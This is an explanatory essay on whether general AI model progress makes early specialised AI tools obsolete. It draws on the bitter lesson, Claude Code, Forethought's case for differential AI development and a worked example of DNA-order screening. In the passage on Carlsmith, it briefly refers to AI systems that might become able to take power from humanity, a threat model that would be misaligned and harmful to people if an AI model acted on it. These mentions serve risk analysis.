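# Does general AI progress sweep away early work on specialised AI tools, and how long does a head start last?

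## The question and the terms it needs

AI tools for a particular job, such as forecasting or negotiation, usually run on a general AI model that another company has trained. As those models improve, they can begin to do on their own what earlier tools needed special engineering to do. Anyone who wants such a tool can therefore pay to build it now or wait until building it costs almost nothing.

In an invented case, a team spends a year building a negotiation aid that interviews each party in private, works out what each would accept, and proposes a deal. Three months after the aid launches, an AI company releases a new general model. A user who types "help the two of us reach a fair agreement" into the new model gets most of what the aid offered. It is hard to say whether the team wasted its year.

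Both halves of the story have real counterparts. In July 2025, CarEdge, an American car-buying company, launched an AI tool that haggles with dealers for customers. Its chief executive said the tool took about four months to develop (Smith, 2025, *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*). CarEdge started from existing language models and added negotiation training, six years of price data from hundreds of thousands of car sales, and alias email addresses and phone numbers that hide the buyer's identity from the dealer. The company says more than 2,000 customers paid for the tool within two months and saved over $1,000 each on average.

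The other half resembles a market that staff at the AI developer Anthropic set up in their office in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company's general model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Copies of the model, with instructions drawn from those interviews, then did all the trading with no further human input and no preset bargaining procedure. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, the staff gave some participants a smaller Claude model. The larger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

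In that market, the choice of model mattered more than what people told it to do. But the goods were things like ping-pong balls and a folding bike, the traders were colleagues, and an instruction about bargaining style gives a model far less information than six years of price data. There is also evidence that design can still add something to a model, at least for a while. In a competition between AI negotiators that MIT Sloan (2026) reported, agents that showed warmth consistently got better outcomes, and some technical tricks, such as making the model reason in written steps before it replied, worked very well.

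### What a general-purpose model is, and what people add to it

A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI model that its developers don't train for any single task. Narrow AI does one job or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives playing chess and ranking search results as examples. A general-purpose model learns patterns from an immense number of examples of text, images or other material. Building a leading one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone uses models that someone else made.

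Instead, they make AI applications. An AI application is a tool that puts a model to one use, and the term includes the tool's software, data, interface and users. ChatGPT and the negotiation aid are both applications in this sense, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside ChatGPT.

Its builders can adapt the model in several ways. Scaffolding, which many engineers call a harness, is the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model that helps it do a task without changing the model itself. In the negotiation aid, scaffolding would have the model question each party, store the answers where the other party cannot see them, draft several deals and score each against both sets of answers. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on data from one field, which here might be records of thousands of past negotiations and how they ended.

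An application can also use data without any training, by looking facts up as it works, as a car negotiator might look up last month's prices. Another addition is tests of quality, which developers call benchmarks or evals. A set of practice disputes with agreed standards for a good settlement would let the team check whether a change improved the aid. The last additions have little to do with AI. Someone has to design an interface that two angry business partners can use, and persuade them to trust it.

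These additions can improve a model greatly when a team first makes them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. They compared the techniques by compute-equivalent gain, which is how much extra training computation would have improved the model's performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. The techniques also needed little computation to develop, with fine-tuning typically using less than 1% of the amount used in the original training. These figures are based on published benchmark scores for models from 2023 and earlier, and they don't measure how long a gain lasts, which is the point in dispute.

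### Who asks, and why

The question in its present form comes from people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Lukas Finnveden raised it in August 2024 in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means the ways a society finds out what is true. Finnveden thought AI forecasting and similar skills would be straightforward to improve in the short run, but expected that much of this work "won't matter" after a couple of years, either because of the bitter lesson (Rich Sutton's claim that general methods which use more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge) or because others with more money would do it better. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt answered part of this worry in Forethought's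 *AI Tools for Existential Security*, arguing that even an improvement that the next generation of models will make obsolete can be worth having if it arrives at the right time.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want some tools early because they expect them to prevent harm. Better forecasts might let governments see a danger coming. Automated negotiation might help AI companies and nations find deals they prefer to racing each other. Automated safety research might keep pace with the systems it is meant to make safe. This strategy is called differential AI development, which means speeding up beneficial kinds of AI relative to dangerous ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that around 30% of people in the existential risk field should focus on such tools. That is a large share of a small field if the tools are about to become trivial to build.

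Finnveden noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy paid a company called FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. For negotiation, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* recommends building an app with a good interface on top of existing language models and starting with low-stakes uses. High-stakes uses need security that the writers think nobody can yet provide.

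Companies face the same problem with their own money. In *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, a 20VC podcast interview from April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a start-up could assume the models would stay as they were and build small things on top, or assume they would keep improving at the same pace. He thought too many had made the first assumption, and his message to them was "we're going to steamroll you". By 2026 investors were pricing in this risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, reported that shares in business software companies fell broadly within days of Anthropic releasing industry-specific plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its general work tool. In China, Zhu Yingli (2026), in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (roughly, "users and revenue, but AI apps are not a good business"), wrote that every independent AI application now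 has to worry about how soon the model will absorb it, as well as about thin profits and dependence on others for access to customers.

Much of the evidence on how fast tools go out of date will come from commercial cases, which are plentiful. But a company judges success slightly differently from a funder who cares about the outcome for everyone. The company needs its advantage to last long enough to earn back the cost, and it can do that with a product that a rival would have launched a month later. For the funder, that product only arrived a month sooner than it would have anyway. Conversely, a tool that nobody wants after six months could ruin its maker and still have done what the funder paid for.

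### Size, duration and lasting effect

Much of the disagreement comes from running together how big a boost is, how long it lasts, and whether it leaves anything behind.

Suppose that people settle 50 of every 100 disputes using general models alone, and 70 using the negotiation aid. The size of the boost is 20 settlements per 100 disputes. Its duration is the time until people would have reached the same settlement rate without the team's work. Size and duration can vary independently. Clever scaffolding might add a lot for three months, while a small collection of private price records might add a little for years.

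An early investment has washed out when the duration ends, meaning that its effect has faded and the world is as it would have been without it. The phrase comes from Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), where Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that an acceleration which "washes out quickly" may still be vital. A capability's consequences can outlast the boost to the capability itself. For example, the rate of settlement can return to where it would have been anyway while a treaty that two governments signed with the aid's help stays in force. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this could happen if the boost falls in a critical period, a time when having or lacking a capability has lasting consequences. Most months are presumably not critical for most tools, so the argument needs a reason to think that the boost would come in months that are.

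### Three clocks

Duration itself hides a further confusion, because people measure it from different events.

A head start can be timed in three ways. The first is the catch-up time, which is how long an unaided general-purpose model takes to match the tool as first built. People usually mean this when they say that a new model "killed" a product. The second is the date when the remaining advantage reaches zero. The remaining advantage is how much the same tool still adds when its builders move it to the newer model. It can persist after a quick catch-up, because the tool's builders can use the new model too. The third is the date when someone else would have built the tool. This depends on markets and other people's plans, so testing the tool against a model cannot determine it.

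An invented timeline shows how they differ. The team starts work in month 0. The columns on the right show how many of every 100 disputes people settle with the best means available to them.

| Month | What happens | With the team's work | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team starts | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | The team launches its aid | 70 | 50 |
| 15 | A new general model settles 70 unaided; the team moves its aid to that model | 80 | 70 |
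| 18 | A company launches an equally good aid, as it would have done in any case | 80 | 80 |
| 24 | The next general model settles 85 unaided, and neither aid improves on it | 85 | 85 |

The catch-up time is three months, from month 12 to month 15. This alone understates the return on the team's year of work, because the remaining advantage at month 15 is still 10 settlements per hundred and does not reach zero until month 24. Judging by the remaining advantage alone would credit the team with a full year of usefulness, which is too long because people would have had the company's aid from month 18. The team's investment has washed out by then, although its product still works as well as before.

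The speed-up is how much earlier a capability arrives because of an investment. Here people reach a rate of 70 in month 12 instead of month 15, and a rate of 80 in month 15 instead of month 18, so the speed-up is three months at both levels. If people bring 100 disputes a month, the team's year of work produces 90 extra settlements in the six months after launch, 60 in the first three months and 30 in the next three. The six-month total would be zero if the company had been ready to launch its aid in month 12, though the catch-up time and remaining advantage would be the same. It would be 150 if nobody else had ever planned such an aid.

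The table assumes that moving the aid to a new model takes no time, which makes the team's position look better than it would be. It also assumes that the company launches on the same date whatever the team does. In practice, an early tool might deter a competitor, or attract one by showing that customers exist. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise the first possibility, that a funder's investment only displaces work the market would have paid for, and add that the market may take a year or two to adjust.

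Real products seldom have such neat dates, and accounts of them often mix up the timelines. *'Claude AI Killed My Startup'* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Ira Bodnar, whose start-up Ryze manages online advertising, said the share of sales talks ending in a deal fell from 70% to 20% after an update to Claude. But the update was a connector to Meta's advertising system. Anthropic had built competing software around its model, which is closer to the company's launch in month 18 than to the new model in month 15.

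*AI Is Cannibalising SaaS* (Maguire, 2026) describes one developer running into both problems. Maguire had built a tool that answered questions about a public documentation site, but people gradually stopped using it because general models could already answer those questions well enough. This is absorption, in which a newer general-purpose model does unaided what used to require specialised work. Maguire then considered a version for companies' internal documents, which no public model has seen, and found that Microsoft already sold one. This is a single anecdote, but the two problems had different remedies. A better tool might have helped with the first for a time, whereas the second called for building something different.

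People hold roughly three views on this question. The first is that general progress sweeps early work away, so it is usually better to wait for the next model than to engineer around the current one's faults. The second is that a short head start can be enough, because a lead of only a few months may come at a decisive time. The third, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden develop in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, is that building the software will become the easy part, and that early effort should go into things a new model does not supply by itself, such as hard-to-get data, ways of checking quality, and users with good reason to trust the tool.

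## The view that general progress sweeps early work away

People who would rather wait for the next model than build around the current one often appeal to the bitter lesson. The term comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best by a large margin.

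Sutton's reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers worked as if their computing power would never grow, in which case adding human knowledge of the task would be almost the only way to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and researchers whose methods can use it overtake the others.

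Most chess researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on special hardware and a massive, deep search through possible moves. Many of the researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play chess that way. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves made an enormous amount of earlier work on Go irrelevant.

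In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others did better with statistical models that used less built-in knowledge and more computation. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, later relied even less on built-in knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, cylinders or other hand-chosen features. Today's networks learn their own features and keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object can appear anywhere in the picture.

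Sutton saw the same four steps each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning.

Sutton gave several reasons why hand-built knowledge that helps at first should later do harm. Building it leaves researchers less time to work on methods that scale, and they become attached to what they have made. The knowledge also complicates the system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Suppose the negotiation aid has a rule that it must propose splitting the difference after three rounds. The rule could keep a weak model from repeating itself. A stronger model might detect that one party cares about the delivery date and the other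 about the price, but the rule would prevent it from proposing the better deal.

### From research methods to products

Sutton was writing about how to design learning systems, but software developers have since applied his lesson to products that run on models someone else trained. One of the clearest advocates of this approach is Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which Claude writes and runs software on a programmer's computer.

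In The Light Cone's *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Cherny said that a framed copy of Sutton's essay hangs where the team sits. Cherny estimated that scaffolding can improve performance by perhaps 10–20%, depending on the field, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. A team can therefore build the scaffolding, benefit for a while and rebuild it, or wait a couple of months and probably get the same improvement without building anything. Cherny treats all scaffolding as technical debt, a programmer's term for work that will take someone more time later. At the time of the interview, none of Claude Code's own code was more than about six months old.

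In *Head of Claude Code*, another interview from the same week, published by Lenny's Newsletter, Cherny extended the advice to fine-tuning, saying developers should bet on the more general model and not fine-tune small ones for everything. Cherny also advised against forcing a model through a fixed sequence of steps, saying developers almost always get better results by giving it a goal and some tools and letting it work out the order.

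Code search was an early example. The first versions of Claude Code indexed a programmer's files in advance and fetched passages that looked relevant. The team then tried letting Claude run as many ordinary text searches as it liked. Cherny said in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a May 2025 interview, that this outperformed everything else "by a lot", though the team judged mostly by feel. The change also removed the need for an index, which could go out of date or leak private code. The software developer Atharva Raykar wrote in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* that other makers of coding tools made the same change, and that OpenAI cut the standing instructions in its coding tool, Codex, from about 300 lines to about 100 when it brought in a new model.

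The clearest case is a more recent change to Claude Code's standing instructions. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026) that the team had cut these instructions by 80% for its newest models. Older models still get the full version, so the cut reflects a change in the models and not just a general tidying-up. Shihipar added that the examples in the old instructions had held the newer models back, because Claude was more creative without them. That fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge becomes a hindrance.

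All of these people build coding tools, and coding is one of the areas where general models have improved fastest. Anthropic also earns money when developers rely on its general models. Cherny's 10–20% is a rule of thumb. Some builders give the opposite advice. In a discussion that Sequoia Capital published, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said that prompts can only achieve so much and that really great AI products need fine-tuning. Fireworks sells fine-tuning, so he has a financial interest too.

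Cherny still starts work early, following a rule of building for the model of six months from now, and Claude Code began that way. When Anthropic released it in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10–20% of Cherny's code, and by November it wrote all of it. The early work remained useful because the tool was a thin layer that improved whenever the model did. Cherny also admits misjudging how long parts of it would last. A year earlier, Cherny would have expected the terminal, the text-only window in which Claude Code started, to last about three months, but programmers were still using it in 2026.

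### Three ways for early work to lose its value

Three separate mechanisms can produce the outcome Cherny describes, and people who say a new model will make a tool pointless often have only one in mind.

One is absorption, as when Claude stopped needing most of its instructions. Davidson and colleagues measured gains as equivalent increases in training computation, which allows a rough estimate of the speed. If a technique is worth a fivefold increase, a plain model trained with five times as much computation matches the original model using the technique. If developers multiply their training computation by *r* each year, that takes log 5 ÷ log *r* years, which is about 14 months for an illustrative *r* of 4 and a little over 8 months for an *r* of 10. Better training methods would shorten this time. But this is only the catch-up time, and the remaining advantage could last longer.

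General progress can also make a tool cheaper to build, so that it stays useful but anyone can now make it. Wu told Willison that the time between having an idea and building it had dropped from 6–12 months to perhaps a week. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code to write Claude Cowork in about 10 days. A funder who paid for a year of engineering in 2024 may find that a week would have been enough in 2026. The funder still has the use of the tool in between, so the loss depends on how much that use was worth. The savings are also mainly in writing software, so they help much less when a team needs two governments to agree to a trial.

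The last mechanism is competition from better-funded developers who build the same thing. This can happen even if models stop improving, because a large company can build equally elaborate scaffolding and offer it to far more users. Cherny told Latent Space that Anthropic can build a behaviour into the model, build it into Claude Code, or leave users to assemble it from other tools. Outside teams lack the first option because they have no say in how Anthropic trains Claude.

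The right response depends on the mechanism. A team worried about absorption can work on something that models won't learn soon. If falling cost is the problem, the team may do better to start later or spend less. If a large company is about to build the same thing, the team may need a different project, even one that is technically easier.

### Finnveden's tests

Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought turned two of these mechanisms into tests for choosing projects, and the tests apply well beyond forecasting.

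The first test, which comes from Sutton, is whether a project uses computation rather than human knowledge. Finnveden expects future systems to move freely between kinds of reasoning, so a forecasting tool that takes a model through a fixed series of steps fails this test. A project that uses AI systems to generate large amounts of training data passes, because more computation makes it more productive.

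The second is to avoid what others will build better. Finnveden's examples include training models on artificial data and making agents that can work for longer or use software designed for people. AI companies already have huge incentives to do this work. These improvements would also help with forecasting and research, but a small team would add little to what the companies are doing.

The two tests conflict, because projects that reward large amounts of computation tend to suit the companies that own most of it. Training on artificial data, for example, easily passes the first test but fails the second. Work passes both if it scales with computation but nobody has much commercial reason to do it. Finnveden's main examples are generating and resolving forecasting questions automatically, and running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard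 to check. He also favours benchmarks, because a good one can keep developers working on a problem for a long time.

Passing the tests doesn't show when a project should start. Finnveden worried that automatic question-writing might be much easier with the next generation of models, which is again the problem of falling cost. He also thought failed projects could still be useful, because the people involved may learn skills that let them improve later models faster, and an early demonstration may persuade AI companies or governments to prepare. Even so, he preferred improvements that last for years to ones that last for months.

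### How far Sutton's cases apply

Sutton was describing the long run. Speech recognition took decades to move to general methods, and the same shift in Go came 20 years after chess. He says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short run, which would include a tool that has to work for one year. So his essay is poor support for telling someone with an urgent problem to wait.

Defenders of the view can reply that the long run has become much shorter. Wu said in 2025 that Anthropic tended to release a model every couple of months, and Cherny's team expects to throw code away within six months. If a cycle that used to take decades now takes months, even a one-year project can last long enough for its hand-built parts to get in the way. This seems right for coding tools, but testing it elsewhere would require measurements that Sutton's historical cases cannot supply.

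General methods are also different from general models. The chess program that beat Kasparov used search, a general method, but it could only play chess. Sutton's cases therefore count against writing human knowledge into a tool, but they don't show that a model trained for everything will beat a tool that learns one job.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, by the blogger dbreunig, recounts how the chess program Stockfish used to judge positions by rules that people had written, while its rival Leela learned to judge them by playing games at enormous scale. Stockfish's developers then borrowed the technique, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and put it inside their own fast search. Stockfish overtook Leela and can run on a phone. dbreunig presents this as a case against the bitter lesson, but it partly supports the lesson, because learning replaced the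 hand-written rules even though the specialised program survived.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing the structure of networks, choosing how to train them, and collecting and labelling the examples. Image-recognition networks can recognise objects anywhere in a picture because people designed them to. Networks could perform poorly where designers had left something out. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake that no person who knows stop signs are red would make. Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including human work and electricity, and warned that improvement in computer chips was slowing.

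Brooks was right that people still do a great deal of the work, but he underestimated how much companies would spend on computation. According to an early 2026 assessment for the economics site Econlib, private American investment in AI may exceed $100 billion a year, and this spending made Sutton's methods succeed. Brooks's reply is also little comfort to someone building a small tool, because if human ingenuity has moved into designing and training large models, it has moved to the companies that the toolmaker fears. A small team with access to the right people may still be better placed to collect data.

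Other critics have asked what kinds of task the lesson fits. Katherine Bailey, in a reply quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning*, pointed out that what researchers measure in speech recognition and computer vision is close to what they want. In 2025, dbreunig made a similar point about offices. Winning at chess is easy to define, but most organisations struggle to define their goals, and much of what their staff do never becomes data. In a negotiation, too, signed agreements are easy to count, but a mediator also cares whether the parties keep to them and whether one party bullied the other.

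Finnveden thinks that people who build technology usually get quicker and clearer feedback than people who work on forecasting, policy or philosophy. If so, general models should improve faster at coding than at the tasks many funders in this field care about, and experience with Claude Code would lead us to overestimate how quickly tools for those tasks go out of date. But poor feedback also affects toolmakers, because a team that cannot measure how good a settlement is cannot reliably tell whether its tool beats the plain model.

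Reliability may also lag behind average ability. The Econlib piece describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which scaling raises average quality but leaves unpredictable errors on tasks that look much like ones the system handles well. Users of a general model see benchmark averages, but they need to know whether it will get their own case right. If one bad answer from a tool has serious consequences, checks designed for its job could stay useful even after general models match its average quality.

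Sutton doubts that today's general-purpose models are a good example of his "bitter lesson". In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. When Patel asked why such a model could not be the starting point for a system that learns from experience, Sutton replied that it could in principle, but that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel later compared human text to fossil fuels on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that a limited supply doesn't make it a dead end.

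Their disagreement matters less for toolmakers than it might seem. If Sutton is right, a different kind of general system will eventually replace language models and many of the tools designed around them. That would help early tools only if language models first ran out of useful data and stalled for a few years. They had not stalled by July 2026, when Wu told Willison that the latest Claude model was a step change and could build many features on the first attempt.

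### What the view predicts

The view is hard to test when stated loosely, because its supporters can always say that the next model will catch up. The table lists what should happen within a year or two if each mechanism is strong, and what would count against it.

| Mechanism | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, for scaffolding | The same scaffolding adds less to each new model, and eventually nothing | It adds about as much to a new model as to an old one |
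| Absorption, for fine-tuning | New general models soon beat models trained for one field | Teams that retrain on each new model stay ahead |
| Falling cost | A team that starts a year later can match the tool for a small part of the price | Most of the cost lies in data, testing and winning users, and hardly falls |
| Better-funded developers | A large company offers something equivalent within months, whatever the early team does | The tool stays unbuilt for years unless someone pays for it specially |

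Whether a start-up survives a model release is weak evidence of whether its tool is still useful. Customers may leave because of the price or a rival's marketing, or stay because of long contracts. Measuring the tool's remaining advantage, and not just how long general models take to catch up, requires running the new model both with and without the tool.

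## The view that a short head start can be enough

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the best-developed case for building early, even though they expect early work to fade. In their Forethought appendices, they grant that competition, falling costs and changes in the underlying technology will make it hard to give any AI application a strong and lasting boost. Their example is automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. Unlike people such as Cherny, they conclude that a temporary boost can still be worthwhile if it arrives at a crucial time, or if it compounds for long enough to reach one.

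Either way, early work has to actually speed up an application's arrival. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. They think the possible speed-up may be only weeks or months for an application that is obviously profitable or in fashion. It may be many months or even years for one that earns little, is hard to picture in advance, or is held up by something other than AI. They expect some speed-up to be possible for almost every application, because the growing AI industry has more opportunities than it has people and money to pursue them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden still saw room for this in 2026, when they wrote in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that developers could already build very useful versions of several tools for finding out what is true, but hadn't.

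One crucial period may come if companies automate the research that makes models more capable well before anyone automates alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Safety techniques may then fall behind the systems they are meant for. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that automating alignment research could let companies use enough computation to solve a problem that otherwise looks impossible in the time available.

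A boost compounds when having the tool early makes it easier to improve. Early users of a negotiation aid would give its developers records for training the next version, and a working product could attract investors. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests more broadly that a society with good ways of finding out what is true may also be better at seeing how to improve those methods.

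Suppose each version of a tool leads the field by *L* months, and what the team learns gives the next version a lead *k* times as long. The leads add up to *L* ÷ (1 − *k*) months, so a three-month lead becomes six months in total if *k* is 0.5, and fifteen if *k* is 0.8. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect compounding to go on forever, which here means that *k* is below one. They value compounding because a longer lead is more likely to overlap with a crucial time, though something important still has to happen while the lead lasts.

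A month matters more when general AI is advancing faster. If AI companies released a new model every two years, a team that needed six months to adapt its tool would spend most of its time on the newest model. With a release every two months, roughly the pace Wu described at Anthropic, the same team would always be about three releases behind. So Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care about keeping up with what general models make possible, as well as getting ahead of it. They add that even a small boost could change whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to counter.

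### How often a few months would change the order

Suppose companies that sell made-to-order DNA need a better tool for spotting dangerous orders. At some point, general models will let an amateur disguise such an order well enough to pass today's checks. Let *G* be the number of months from that point until the better tool arrives, so that *G* is negative if the tool comes first.

Nobody knows *G*, so suppose it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 months and a standard deviation of 12. The tool will probably be a little late, but there is about a two-thirds chance that it arrives between 9 months early and 15 months late. Without extra work, it has a 40% chance of coming first.

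Now a funder brings the tool forward by *s* months, so that the gap becomes *G* − *s*. This changes the order only if *G* was between 0 and *s*. If *G* was below 0, the tool was going to be in time anyway, and if *G* was above *s*, it is still late. Writing Φ(*x*) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, the chance of reversing the order is

Φ((*s* − 3) ÷ 12) − Φ(−3 ÷ 12).

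For a three-month speed-up, this chance is 0.50 − 0.40, or about 10%. The table gives the chance for other speed-ups and other amounts of uncertainty, with the mean gap still at 3 months.

| Speed-up | Standard deviation 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 3 months | 34% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 months | 68% | 38% | 20% | 10% |
| 12 months | 84% | 62% | 37% | 20% |

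In the column for 12 months, each of the first few months of speed-up adds about 3 percentage points. Even a very short lead therefore helps, but one month helps only about a third as much as three. Anyone who defends a short lead on these grounds should value a long one much more.

A short speed-up is most likely to change which capability arrives first when the race is close and people can tell that it is close. If the funder expected the tool to be 24 months late, with a standard deviation of 3 months, a three-month speed-up would have practically no chance of changing the order. With a standard deviation of 24 months, the chance would be about 3%, because the funder might be badly wrong about the delay. So it makes sense to look for pairs of capabilities that seem likely to arrive together, even if some other danger is worse.

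Counting only reversals understates the benefit. Even if the tool still arrives late, speeding it up shortens the time in which people can place dangerous orders unnoticed. With the original numbers, a three-month speed-up cuts the average unprotected time from about 6.4 months to 4.8. This reduction matters a lot if an attack is about equally likely in any unprotected month, but much less if the damage is done as soon as the dangerous capability exists.

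However, getting the tool before the dangerous capability would seldom prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that the capability would lead to a catastrophe in one case out of 20 if it came first, and that the tool would prevent half of those. The funder's three months would then have about a one in 400 chance of averting a catastrophe. People who work on existential risk may find that well worth a year of engineering, because they are comparing it with the loss of everything. A funder with ordinary goals could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

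Building the tool sooner also helps only if the DNA companies start using it sooner. If they review their software just once a year, finishing the tool three months earlier may not change when they adopt it.

### Where the argument comes from

*Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the idea under the name "differential technological development". Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how fast technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For nanotechnology, he wanted countries to deploy defences before many independent powers acquired the means of attack.

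In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguished safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes, and their main precedent was low-emission energy. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival, and they concluded that both are sometimes possible.

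Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that the order of inventions is partly an accident. Vaccines, for example, could in principle have come before long sea voyages and would then have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. He also cites the current effort to introduce encryption that quantum computers can't break before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's encryption. This case is unusually favourable because the threat is foreseeable and the remedy acts directly on it. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. That is a reason to prefer a DNA screening tool to a better all-round research assistant.

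It is often unclear which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield proposed under Ronald Reagan, which looked defensive but which many analysts thought would make a first strike more likely. In 2002 Bostrom himself recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on it as differential development. AI tools have the same problem. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for coordination could help a small group seize and keep power. If that is their main effect, getting them three months earlier would make things worse.

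Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in an essay and restated it about a year later in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the earlier essay.

Buterin found one objection to his proposal, from people in AI safety, the most compelling. They said the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world must also slow the dangerous technology down. In response, Buterin considered legal liability for harm caused by AI. If that proved too weak, he would favour having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period.

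In the DNA example, delaying the dangerous capability has the same effect on which comes first as bringing the tool forward by the same amount of time. A delay of one to two years would have a 37–56% chance of reversing the order, compared with 10% for the three-month speed-up. A long delay would therefore be far more valuable than the speed-up, if it is achievable.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing a technology down is an option, but a less promising one than speeding one up. People who want the technology will oppose slowing it, and if one developer holds back, another may step in. Speeding something up needs no consensus. Sandberg adds that a good project can go ahead even if most funders fail to see its value, because it needs only one. But by the same reasoning, one mistaken funder is enough to launch a tool that everyone else correctly thinks is harmful. Being able to act alone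 is therefore an advantage only for tools whose benefits are fairly clear.

Differential AI development applies the general idea to kinds of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt divide it into work on applications and work on paradigms, the basic designs on which developers build later systems. A safer paradigm might produce systems whose reasoning people can inspect. Influence over a paradigm could last much longer than influence over an application, because later work depends on it, but wealthy companies usually develop the dominant paradigms. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on applications, where a small group has more chance of making a difference, and accept that the difference may be short-lived.

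The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a closely related case in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, people use AI that is still safe to improve safety research, forecast risks and get better at holding back when they need to. Carlsmith argues that people have to make the safety loop either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

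The best time to do this would be what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, when AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet take power from humanity. If the sweet spot lasts six months and a safety team needs three to adapt its methods to the new systems, the team loses half of it. Preparing the data, tests and software in advance could save most of those three months, even if the preparation is useless a year later.

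Carlsmith is not sure that a sweet spot will exist. Systems capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over, or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot passes before anyone can use it. He also sees a risk that people will waste time on work they could do far more efficiently after one more improvement in AI. So his case supports being ready for a particular level of capability, which may differ from building a finished tool as soon as possible.

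### Nobody can date the critical period

The DNA calculation requires only an estimate of the gap between two arrivals, and people may know that gap better than either date. So a plan that depends on a lead arriving at the right moment may not require knowing when that moment is.

Suppose the arrival dates of the screening tool and the dangerous capability each have a standard deviation of 24 months. If the dates were unrelated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 34 months. But the tool and the capability both depend on general models, so if one comes early the other probably will too. With a correlation of 0.875 between the dates, the standard deviation of the gap falls to 12 months. The correlation is a guess, and it would be lower for a tool held up by something other than AI, such as a change in the law.

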